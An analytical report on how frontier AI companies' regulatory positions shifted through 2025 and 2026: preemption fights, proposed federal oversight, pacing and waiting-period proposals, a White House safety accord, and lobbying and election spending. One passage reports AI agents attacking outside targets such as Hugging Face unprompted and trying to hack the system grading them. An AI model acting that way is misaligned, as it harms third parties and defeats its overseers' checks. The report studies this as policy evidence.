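In 2025 the House of Representatives went further than OpenAI had asked and passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI as part of a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. Later that month, the R Street Institute's *Blue State AI Regulations Could Threaten U.S. Competitiveness* still made the security argument, warning that more than 1,000 pending state and local laws could weaken America against China.

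In November, Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). On 11 December he turned to an executive order. The order could not override any state law by itself, so it directed the attorney general to form a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws. It also cut off states with "onerous" laws from part of the money in a federal broadband programme.

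The effect on the states was mixed. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 law with a milder one, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. Federal pressure may have contributed, but Governor Polis had already asked legislators to rework the law. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in the same month as Trump's order. Connecticut passed a broad AI law in 2026, although the technology companies' trade group had asked for a veto.

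The administration kept trying to override state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override state laws like Colorado's where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

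In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill in June 2026 that would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. In July they introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers for outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, published in July, lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the bill's targets. The preemption was close to what Lehane had asked for, but the bill also included binding federal duties in the same areas. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had passed committee and none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

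Meanwhile, the government had obtained much of what Lehane had offered in exchange for legal protection, which the labs still did not have. Shortly before the June draft, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Mollenkamp.

In November Trahan changed the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause into a "floor", which would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal law does. Labs would still have to follow any state's stricter rules, and officials or judges would have to decide which laws count as more protective. At the end of November 2026 Congress had passed no law preempting state AI rules. The RAISE Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and Democrats would take control of the House that month.

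## Which binding federal powers do the companies now ask for?

In March 2025 OpenAI and Google wanted government testing to stay voluntary. In June 2026 both companies, along with Anthropic, published plans for federal oversight of frontier AI that would impose binding duties on the labs. Only Anthropic clearly proposed letting the government stop a release. By the end of November Anthropic's chief executive wanted that power to cover models that a lab uses only internally, and OpenAI's leaders were calling for limits on how capable AI may become.

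### The plans

Dario Amodei gave Anthropic's reasons in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published with the company's Advanced AI Framework. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew quite how the dangers would appear or how to test for them, and that an early law might have created paperwork while missing the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first. In 2025 it said that testing should become compulsory if there was evidence of critical risks. Amodei later took the hacking abilities of Anthropic's own model, Mythos Preview, as proof that AI models had become tools of "national strategic consequence", and the company judged that the evidence it had called for now existed.

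OpenAI (2026) published a policy agenda on 3 June and, in the same month, the blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. In July Lehane defended the blueprint's main idea, "reverse federalism", in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. Under this approach, Congress would base a national law on the safety laws that states had already passed, which Lehane had mostly wanted to get rid of in 2025. The federal government would lead the testing of the most advanced systems, because no state has the necessary expertise, resources and access.

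Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization" (FARO), a private body that the industry would fund and a federal agency would supervise. One of Google's models for it is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers. Independent directors and industry representatives would sit on the board, and the FARO could pay market salaries to attract people who understand AI.

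In his essay *The Future Is for Everyone*, Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, rejects government review before release and argues that America could lose its lead if a model is delayed "even by a month", as Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues report in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (2026).

| Company | Who tests | Who can stop a release | What the public sees | Role of security agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
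| Anthropic | The developer and an independent evaluator, perhaps later a government agency | A government agency, possibly only through a court | Safety plan, test results, a risk report every six months, the evaluator's review | Relevant agencies receive incident reports |
| OpenAI | CAISI and evaluators that it certifies | Nobody outside the company | Safety plan | Testing for national-security risks is a federal job, but a civilian office leads it |
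| Google | The developer, with a yearly outside audit of its procedures | No explicit power | Safety plan; audit reports stay confidential | Early access to models with advanced abilities in sensitive fields |
| Meta | The government, on partly trained models | Nobody outside the company | Nothing specific | Labs share models and technical staff with the government during training |

### Who could stop a release

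Amodei bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground an unsafe aircraft. In the June essay he wrote that frontier models should have to pass technical tests, and that the release of a model that fails should be "blocked or reversed". This power would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

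The framework is less definite than the essay. Anthropic recommends reporting duties and fines outright, but it lists ways of blocking models only as options, and adds that policymakers could begin with something lighter. In the main option, an agency could act in four situations:

- the lab had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations;
- the outside evaluator was unqualified or had an interest in the result;
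- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the lab's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could then fine the lab, bar it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

Anthropic also suggested ways to restrain the agency. The agency might have to go to court for every remedy, with a fast route for imminent dangers, or it might have to rely entirely on the four violations and never on its own view of the risk. The second restraint would protect a lab from officials who dislike it, but the evaluator would then make the real decision. Suppose an intelligence service learned that a terrorist group had found a way around a model's safeguards. If the evaluator had already approved the model, the agency could not act on the intelligence until someone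 repeated the evaluation, even though Amodei justifies the agency's power partly by national security.

So the choice of evaluator matters a lot. The framework would bar evaluators with a financial stake in the lab, and it warns against "evaluator shopping", in which labs look for the least demanding evaluator. To prevent this, agencies could rate the evaluators and assign the best ones to labs at random.

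OpenAI wanted better testing but no federal veto over releases. *Building A Stronger AI Safety Authority* proposed that CAISI help set standards, certify evaluators and track how much AI is speeding up its own development. Another OpenAI post, *Keeping America out in front on AI*, describes a clear review process as a route to timely release instead of an "unpredictable bottleneck". The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release, and that most of the necessary institutions and definitions did not exist yet. If CAISI found that a model could help someone make a pathogen, OpenAI would still decide whether to launch it. Launching it anyway would probably be embarrassing and perhaps legally risky, so the finding would give OpenAI some reason not to.

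The state laws OpenAI wanted Congress to build on are also fairly mild. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills had failed. A federal law based on the ones that passed would require the labs to continue their current practice, but it would not make them much safer than they already try to be.

Under Google's plan, a lab would attest to the FARO before each major release that it had followed its published safety plan and applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risks. Outside audits would at first check only whether the lab had followed its own procedures, so a lab with a weak plan could pass. Google wanted audits of the models themselves later, once the FARO had agreed on standards, and the private regulators it cites as examples enforce binding rules on their members. A FARO might therefore eventually gain the power to stop a release. But Google did not say what should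 happen if the FARO disbelieved a lab's attestation. Google's proposed test for frontier models also covers only cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not loss of control, which Anthropic includes in its list of dangers.

Zuckerberg's warning about a month's delay looks exaggerated even if China is only seven to eight months behind. Delaying every model by a month would shorten that lead by only one month, unless the labs need each released model to build the next one.

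Microsoft has asked for the strongest power, a regulator's authority to license both frontier models and the data centres used to train them. However, Pielemeier and colleagues had to rely on a 2023 document for this, so it is weak evidence of what Microsoft wants now.

### What the public would learn

The public would learn the most under Anthropic's plan. Besides its safety plan and test results, a lab would have to publish a risk report every six months. The report would also have to cover models the lab uses only internally if they are substantially riskier than the ones it sells. It should let an outsider follow most of the reasoning and reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk. The evaluator would publish a review stating whether it agrees with the lab. Anthropic also wanted legal protection for employees who report dangers, and penalties for labs that mislead the agency.

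Google preferred to keep audit reports confidential, so that nobody could misuse the security findings or copy the lab's technology. Labs would also get a chance to plan corrections before the auditor finished the report. Both rules are common in ordinary auditing. Together they mean the public could read a lab's promises but would have to trust the FARO on whether the lab had kept them.

OpenAI's demands are somewhere between these. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, OpenAI wanted every state law to require a public safety plan, independent audits and incident reports, and supported mandatory whistleblower protection. Zuckerberg's essay doesn't mention outside audits.

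### What the security agencies would get

None of the three June plans gives the main work to the security agencies. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, noticed that OpenAI repeatedly tried to give responsibility to CAISI and avoid concentrating power in the NSA. This is consistent with Lehane's 2025 request for a single point of contact at the Commerce Department. Google suggested that Commerce, Treasury or Energy supervise the FARO. Anthropic did not choose an agency, but Amodei wanted protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions whichever one Congress picked.

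The security agencies would mostly get early access. Google wrote that labs should notify the government of models that advance the state of the art in sensitive fields and let it try them early. Trump's executive order of June 2026 had already set this up on a voluntary basis. The FARO would not interfere with these programmes, and some of its staff would hold security clearances so they could use classified information.

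Zuckerberg would give the government the earliest look at a model, before its training is finished. The government could then start preparing for the model's abilities months before release, for example by fixing the kinds of software flaws it finds. But a partly trained model is an unreliable guide to the finished one, because later training adds abilities as well as safeguards. The plan would help the government defend itself against a dangerous model but give it no way to keep the model from other people.

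### Pacing the frontier

On 12 September Amodei went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that labs have to slow down the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process usually called recursive self-improvement.

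The other reason was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets without being asked to, including the company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave no calculation for either figure. He also mentioned less severe incidents at Anthropic, and thought every lab should act as if the OpenAI incident had been its own.

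He proposed three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its promises and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Some such agreements are legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China, while keeping the export controls.

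The first step makes the others possible, since a lab has little reason to slow down if it can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same. It is also the only one a company can take alone. In the second, companies ask the government to permit, and perhaps supervise, an agreement between competitors to improve their products more slowly, which would be considered scandalous in most industries.

Amodei thought a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, because the models then were too weak to show the faults that researchers now need to study. He wrote that with current models, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sam Altman agreed within hours, and that Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the general direction.

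### The White House accord

Seventeen days later, the labs signed something much weaker. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes a two-page document with the signatures of Trump, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. It calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

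- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too;
- an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

None of the four layers involves the government. The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on safety standards, and the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as telling companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves.

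Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators, which is generous to the accord. His evaluators would work inside the lab, examine how it trains its models and report incidents, while the accord's auditor would report to the company's own board. Still, Zuckerberg signed the accord, which calls for outside audits. The accord may also help a future Congress, because a company will find it hard to call a rule unworkable after promising the president to follow it.

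### The statements of 30 November

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an outline for a federal law. Its five elements are risk assessments, compulsory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. According to the details quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), a lab would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block training and internal use as well as commercial release, under a defined procedure meant to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

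The extension to internal use matters because the June framework was mostly about models already on the market. A model that a lab uses only internally can still help build a more dangerous one, escape, or be stolen.

The speed limit would impose a waiting period. When a lab finished a model significantly more capable than its earlier ones, it could not use the new model to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days. An agency could extend the wait substantially. During the wait, researchers would study the new model and keep using the old one to help build the next.

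This last detail limits how much a wait would slow AI progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by about four months, because the older model is only slightly worse at research. Lifland estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates rely on a forecasting model from Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, so they are not independent, and Lifland stressed how uncertain they are. But the estimated delays are far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September. Gaining that much time would require the other parts of his plan or a much longer wait.

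Anthropic meanwhile adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and postponed the main training of its next model by six weeks. Lifland's calculations suggest that the 14-day wait matters more. If Anthropic kept it up, it would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks. The six-week postponement would delay dangerous abilities by two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime, though Lifland thought this estimate was somewhat too low.

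Altman and Brockman published a memo on the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that OpenAI looks at AI from commercial, national and human points of view. They argued that competition drives progress and countries have a growing interest in having the most capable systems, but that people also have to keep control of their own future. They proposed limiting how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and requiring labs to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold.

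Unusually, the memo's limits would apply even if the safety research succeeded. Altman and Brockman warned that perfectly aligned AI, meaning AI with the goals its developers intended, could still be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The weakness is that the limits would be "evolving". Downes (2026), in a commentary that shares the memo's title, *People must remain in control of the future*, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, since speed limits and drug standards also change. But an evolving limit restrains a lab only if someone other than the lab decides when to raise it.

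VandeHei and Allen report that on the same day Hassabis endorsed a proposal by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Concern inside the labs may help explain the timing. Many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly believed their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful models, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

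### What happened to the race with China

Axios (2025) reported in March 2025 that the top AI companies had gone from begging for regulation to projecting confidence about beating China. By the end of 2026, they had largely returned to asking for regulation. Because they have reversed their position twice in about three years, it may change again.

In 2025 the companies' security argument was mainly about foreign governments and foreign thieves, and most of the remedies restrained others, such as state legislators, copyright holders, smugglers or foreign data centres. In 2026 Amodei and Altman describe a threat inside their own companies, and the remedies restrain the labs. This makes the argument more credible because a company gains less from it, though a rule that binds every lab can still benefit the leading one.

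Amodei still argues from the race with China. He rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In the June essay he compared a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War. He wanted democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and chipmaking equipment among its members and denies them to everyone else. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in Part 2 Amodei backed three pending bills on chips and argued that America's lead was large enough to allow reasonable precautions. So he now uses China to argue for tighter chip controls, and no longer to argue against regulation at home. Zuckerberg still uses it to argue against regulation. Google's paper also cites "speed to market in a global race", and calls missing out on AI's benefits the greatest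 risk of all.

Whether America can take the precautions and stay ahead depends on the size of its lead. Amodei's example from early 2025 assumed a lead of two years. If the lead is actually seven to eight months and a 60-day wait sets American developers back about four months, the wait alone would use up more than half of it. The loss might be smaller, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would probably slow down a little too. Chip controls could also lengthen the lead, if they worked better than they have so far.

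Lifland draws a different conclusion from the same facts. He thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, not one or two, and that no American lead is long enough for that. He would pause AI research now and try very hard to reach an agreement with China. He would resume research only if that failed, and then as slowly as possible. Amodei also wants talks with China, and welcomed the hotline for AI incidents that the White House set up with Beijing in September, but he relies on talks much less. They disagree mostly about how hard the safety problem is. America might manage it alone if a year or two of careful work is enough, but otherwise a slowdown at home would delay the danger without removing it.

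### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan obvious "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that testing and audits are fixed costs, which a large lab with a single family of models can absorb. He argued that they would not work for the many small, customised models that ordinary businesses are starting to use.

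The companies do not seem to have answered him directly, but they had addressed the charge before. In September Amodei wrote that Anthropic had argued for regulation even when this brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture. OpenAI wrote in a policy statement that duties should be proportionate to a model's abilities and risks, and that a federal law should not entrench incumbents or become a disguised restriction on open models.

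Thresholds answer Sacks's objection better than good intentions do. Anthropic's June framework exempts all but the largest developers, and Google would start with models trained with 10^26 operations, the figure that the state laws use. A business that adapts a small model for its own customers would fall far below both thresholds, so the objection mostly doesn't apply to these proposals.

It could become more relevant later. Anthropic expects the computing power needed for a dangerous model to fall, and suggests that a threshold based on abilities may then make sense. Google wants to replace its numerical threshold with one based on abilities promptly. A small company with a very capable model could then face the same duties as a large one. That would be hard on the small company, but exempting small developers makes sense only as long as they can't build dangerous models. As VandeHei and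 Allen note, safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially ones that anybody can download and strip of their safeguards.

Companies can also capture a regulator by influencing its rules, even if those rules place no burden on small rivals. Google's FARO is more exposed to this than Amodei's plan, since the industry would fund it and sit on its board, and large labs would have the most staff to spare for writing standards. A federal agency would have the final say, but it would depend heavily on the FARO's expertise. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that by proposing a new regulator for frontier models and leaving most other uses of AI to existing law, Google influences which harms lawmakers think of as AI problems.

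### Where Congress stands

Nearly all of this depends on Congress. Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to VandeHei and Allen.

The labs also want different things from a federal law. OpenAI hopes for a single national regime. Anthropic opposes overriding state laws on catastrophic risks unless Congress passes something at least as strict as the strongest measures in its framework. Even then, it doesn't want compliance to give labs immunity from lawsuits. In Part 2, quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling". Trahan's November version of the FRONTIER Act takes this approach, so on that point it is closer to Anthropic's position than to OpenAI's.

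A bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. If the next Congress is as slow as this one, the labs will decide for themselves how to use the models that Amodei expects to be dangerous within 6 to 12 months.

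## Do the positions follow the companies' commercial interests?

In 2025 the companies' positions mostly followed their commercial interests. Nearly everything that Google, Microsoft and Nvidia asked for, and much of what OpenAI asked for, was predictable from how each company earned its money. Anthropic's positions were less predictable. It passed up relief from state laws and later gave up some revenue, although it also had business reasons for several of its requests.

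| Request | What the business would suggest | What the companies asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Nvidia and the cloud companies lose sales. Labs that only buy chips lose little, and gain if Chinese rivals get fewer. | Nvidia, Microsoft and Google wanted lighter rules for friendly countries. OpenAI wanted the same, with tougher rules for China. Anthropic wanted tighter rules for both. |
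| Preemption | Every developer saves on compliance. | OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted relief from state laws. Anthropic did not ask for it and supported California's SB 53. |
| Fair use | Every developer saves on licences. | OpenAI and Google asked for it. Anthropic did not. |
| Security help | Labs want free intelligence and few duties. | The labs asked for roughly that in 2025. In 2026 Anthropic proposed binding duties. |
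| Binding tests | Labs avoid anything that delays a product, unless it delays rivals more. | OpenAI and Google wanted voluntary tests in 2025 and accepted some binding duties in 2026. Anthropic went further both times. |

### Chips and the cloud

Google is the clearest case. It rents out computing power around the world, and it complained that the diffusion rule burdened American cloud providers. It supported better enforcement against smugglers, which would cost a cloud company very little. Microsoft's Brad Smith openly tied his position to the company's business, arguing that exports helped pay for its investments.

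Anthropic's request for tighter controls looks like more of a sacrifice because the request set the company against Microsoft and Nvidia, as the Semafor reporter Jones (2025) pointed out in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*. But the controls could also help Anthropic, which buys computing power and doesn't sell chips. They leave its Chinese competitors with fewer chips and may leave more for American buyers.

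Amazon and Google both rent computing power to Anthropic and have invested in it, and both sell cloud services abroad. A company anxious to please them would have kept quiet about the diffusion rule's middle tier. Still, Amodei does not seem to have cared much about the rule. Jones quotes him as calling it a "less immediate concern" because it was further up the supply chain.

OpenAI also buys chips, and its proposals for China were about as strict as Anthropic's. The two labs disagreed about the middle tier, preemption and copyright, although they are in nearly the same business. The disagreement about preemption may arise partly because OpenAI sells to the general public much more than Anthropic does, so it has more to fear from state laws on consumer chatbots. The disagreement about copyright is harder to explain by differences in their business, because both labs train on other people's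 work. Anthropic may have left the argument to OpenAI and Google, since it would benefit from a favourable rule whoever asked for it.

### State laws and tests

Regulatory capture is another possible explanation for Anthropic's behaviour. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), rules tend over time to reflect what concentrated industries want, because these industries have more money than the public and more at stake in each rule. The danger is greater where technology changes fast and companies know much more about it than officials do.

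In Anthropic's case, the theory might be that the company sells mostly to businesses, which like a careful supplier, and that a law making rivals do what Anthropic already does would cost it little. That explains its support for SB 53 quite well, and also its interest in compulsory testing. Jones noted that such a rule wouldn't change much for Anthropic, which had already volunteered Claude 3.5 Sonnet for tests by the American and British governments. However, OpenAI had agreed to similar tests, so the rule would have changed little for it too, yet it still wanted testing to remain voluntary.

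No request could count as evidence against this theory, because a company that opposes a rule can be said to want to avoid costs, and one that supports a rule can be said to want to burden its rivals. There is also some doubt about how often technology companies support rules to burden rivals. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that large technology companies have often turned existing rules to their advantage instead of seeking new barriers against competitors. This claim is more credible because the paper opposes a central AI regulator, and the opposite claim would have better supported that position.

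### Anthropic's Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic's terms of service already excluded China, but Chinese companies could use its models through subsidiaries elsewhere. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (4 September 2025), Anthropic closed that route by banning any organisation more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, wherever the organisation operates. Its main reason was that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data and cooperate with the intelligence services.

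The next day, Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported that a company executive had told the Financial Times the move would cost Anthropic revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars". The report does not name the executive or give the period the figure covers, and outsiders can't check it. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion at the time, according to RTÉ, so it could afford the loss. Even so, this is one of the few cases in which a lab estimated how much revenue it would lose by acting on its security argument and then accepted the loss.

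The ban had commercial benefits as well. Anthropic warned that these customers might use distillation to improve their own models and compete with American companies, which include Anthropic. It also used the announcement to repeat its requests for strong export controls and more energy projects, so the ban supported its lobbying. But many of the lost customers presumably wanted only to write software or answer emails. If Anthropic had worried only about copying, it could have monitored them more closely and kept much of the money.

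### OpenAI's changes of position since 2023

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman proposed to a Senate subcommittee a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. He wanted the standards to include tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself, and he wanted independent experts to audit compliance.

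Altman was less enthusiastic about a law that legislators were actually writing. Nine days later, Reuters reported in a headline that OpenAI might leave the European Union "if regulations bite" (cited in Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). Altman soon said the company had no plans to leave.

By March 2025 OpenAI wanted voluntary tests and relief from state laws. In its June 2026 agenda it again accepted binding duties, but not an agency that could stop a release. This was still weaker than Altman's 2023 proposal for a licensing agency, which could have stopped a model by refusing it a licence. Altman and Brockman's call in November for limits on capabilities came closer to that proposal.

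Business interests can explain the first change. OpenAI had the best-known models in 2023, and licences would have slowed the companies trying to catch up. By 2025 DeepSeek had shown that a competitor outside American law could get close, so American licences would have done less to hold competitors back. But politics explains the change equally well, because senators in 2023 wanted to hear about regulation and by 2025 the White House wanted to hear about dominance.

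The latest change fits both explanations less well. In the autumn of 2026, the White House wanted companies to regulate themselves, and a cap on capabilities would limit what OpenAI can sell. But OpenAI had other reasons to sound cautious, including frightened employees and a hostile public.

Anthropic has been steadier, but it also confused lawmakers. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that the company's draft safety bill included federal preemption, which Anthropic had broadly opposed. One of its senior policy officials then walked back parts of the bill. The clause was not a complete reversal, because Anthropic had long been willing to accept preemption in return for strict federal rules. Whether the clause was a concession to business depends on how strict the rest of the bill was.

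### Lobbying

Companies must report to Congress what they spend on federal lobbying. Both labs spent little at first. Anthropic spent $210,000 in 2023, its first year of federal lobbying, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. In the first half of 2026, it spent more than in all of 2025.

| Company | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
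|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million |

The first column comes from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and the second from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Nvidia spent $1.25 million in the second quarter. For the third quarter, Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* found that the three companies together spent about $7.5 million, 23 percent more than in the previous quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, well above the $4.4 million total from the other figures, so the group must have counted more broadly.

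The older companies still lobby much more. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta alone spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working in the first quarter for Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI, more than half of them for Alphabet and Meta.

These figures show how much a company cares about policy in Washington, but not which policies it wants. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards among Anthropic's lobbying topics in the second quarter. Nvidia could also report lobbying on export controls while asking for the opposite of what Anthropic wants.

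### Election money

AI developers and a handful of executives and investors have put far more money into politics through outside groups. Some of these groups are super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) put the total at over $180 million ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. The centre campaigns for limits on such spending.

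Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million (Stan, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. The network had announced a second gift of the same size from the couple, but Brockman told OpenAI staff in June 2026 that they had no plans to give more. In April, the network claimed to have raised more than $140 million, though that total may have included pledges (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026).

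Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave the group's nonprofit arm $20 million in February and another $20 million in July, on condition that none of it be used to influence elections (Anthropic, 2026). The condition matters less than it seems, because Anthropic's money can pay for public education, which frees other donors' money for campaigns. Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

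The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. That month, OpenAI proposed basing a federal law on state safety laws, including the RAISE Act, while Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president had helped fund, was trying to defeat Bores.

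OpenAI did distance itself, writing in June that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI", and Brockman had said that he donated in a personal capacity. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) adds that some employees promised more than $200,000 to a rival super PAC. But $25 million from the company's president is a good reason to doubt that all of its leaders wanted strong state laws. In October, Curi quoted a similar comment from Bores, who had his own reasons to be suspicious. He called OpenAI's proposals vague and thought the company ultimately wanted to block the states.

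Some of the spending promoted the China argument itself. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* describes a WIRED investigation into Build American AI, a nonprofit with ties to a fundraising group that leading technology figures support. The nonprofit reportedly paid social media influencers to promote American AI and warn that Chinese progress endangered jobs, privacy and national security. Those who paid for the message probably expected it to persuade people, and they may also have believed it. Viewers who did not know about the payments could not take them into account.

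### Research on corporate influence

If companies were capturing regulators through written comments, one might expect them to overwhelm officials with technical evidence. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* with 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. They used language models to find the sources each comment cited, checked the results against comments they had annotated by hand, and compared types of commenters, controlling for comment length.

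Businesses included fewer citations in their comments than any other kind of organisation. Comments of the same length from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, a share not reliably different from that of other groups. Of all self-citations, 55 percent came from 38 organisations, ten of them businesses.

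So there is little sign that companies capture officials by submitting large amounts of evidence. But the study covers businesses of all kinds, not only frontier labs, and Tran and colleagues could not measure whether officials changed their minds. A company that can lobby the Commerce Department directly may not need to cite evidence in its written submissions. The result does fit the labs' 2025 submissions, in which important claims often had no source or linked to the company's own essays.

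Calls for more evidence can serve a company's commercial interests too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a "deny and delay playbook" that industries have used to put off regulation until long after it was needed. It also reports that five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies, and that one of the five was a vice president at Meta. In 2025 Anthropic wanted to wait for evidence before tests became compulsory. That position was open to the same criticism, but it looks better now that the company has accepted the consequences.

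Work on the language of an "AI race" is more argument than measurement. Abiri, a law professor, quotes OpenAI's and Google's 2025 submissions as examples of what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. He argues that giving them up makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow companies down a lot, and the extra speed makes the country safer. He disputes the first assumption by reporting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two in thirteen months. This is a good objection to preemption but a weaker one to chip controls, which try to maintain the gap by slowing China down.

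Abiri also thinks the belief survives because it serves powerful interests. According to a critique quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the US-China race is largely a fiction that people who profit from investments and permissive rules help to spread, and the real race is mostly between American companies.

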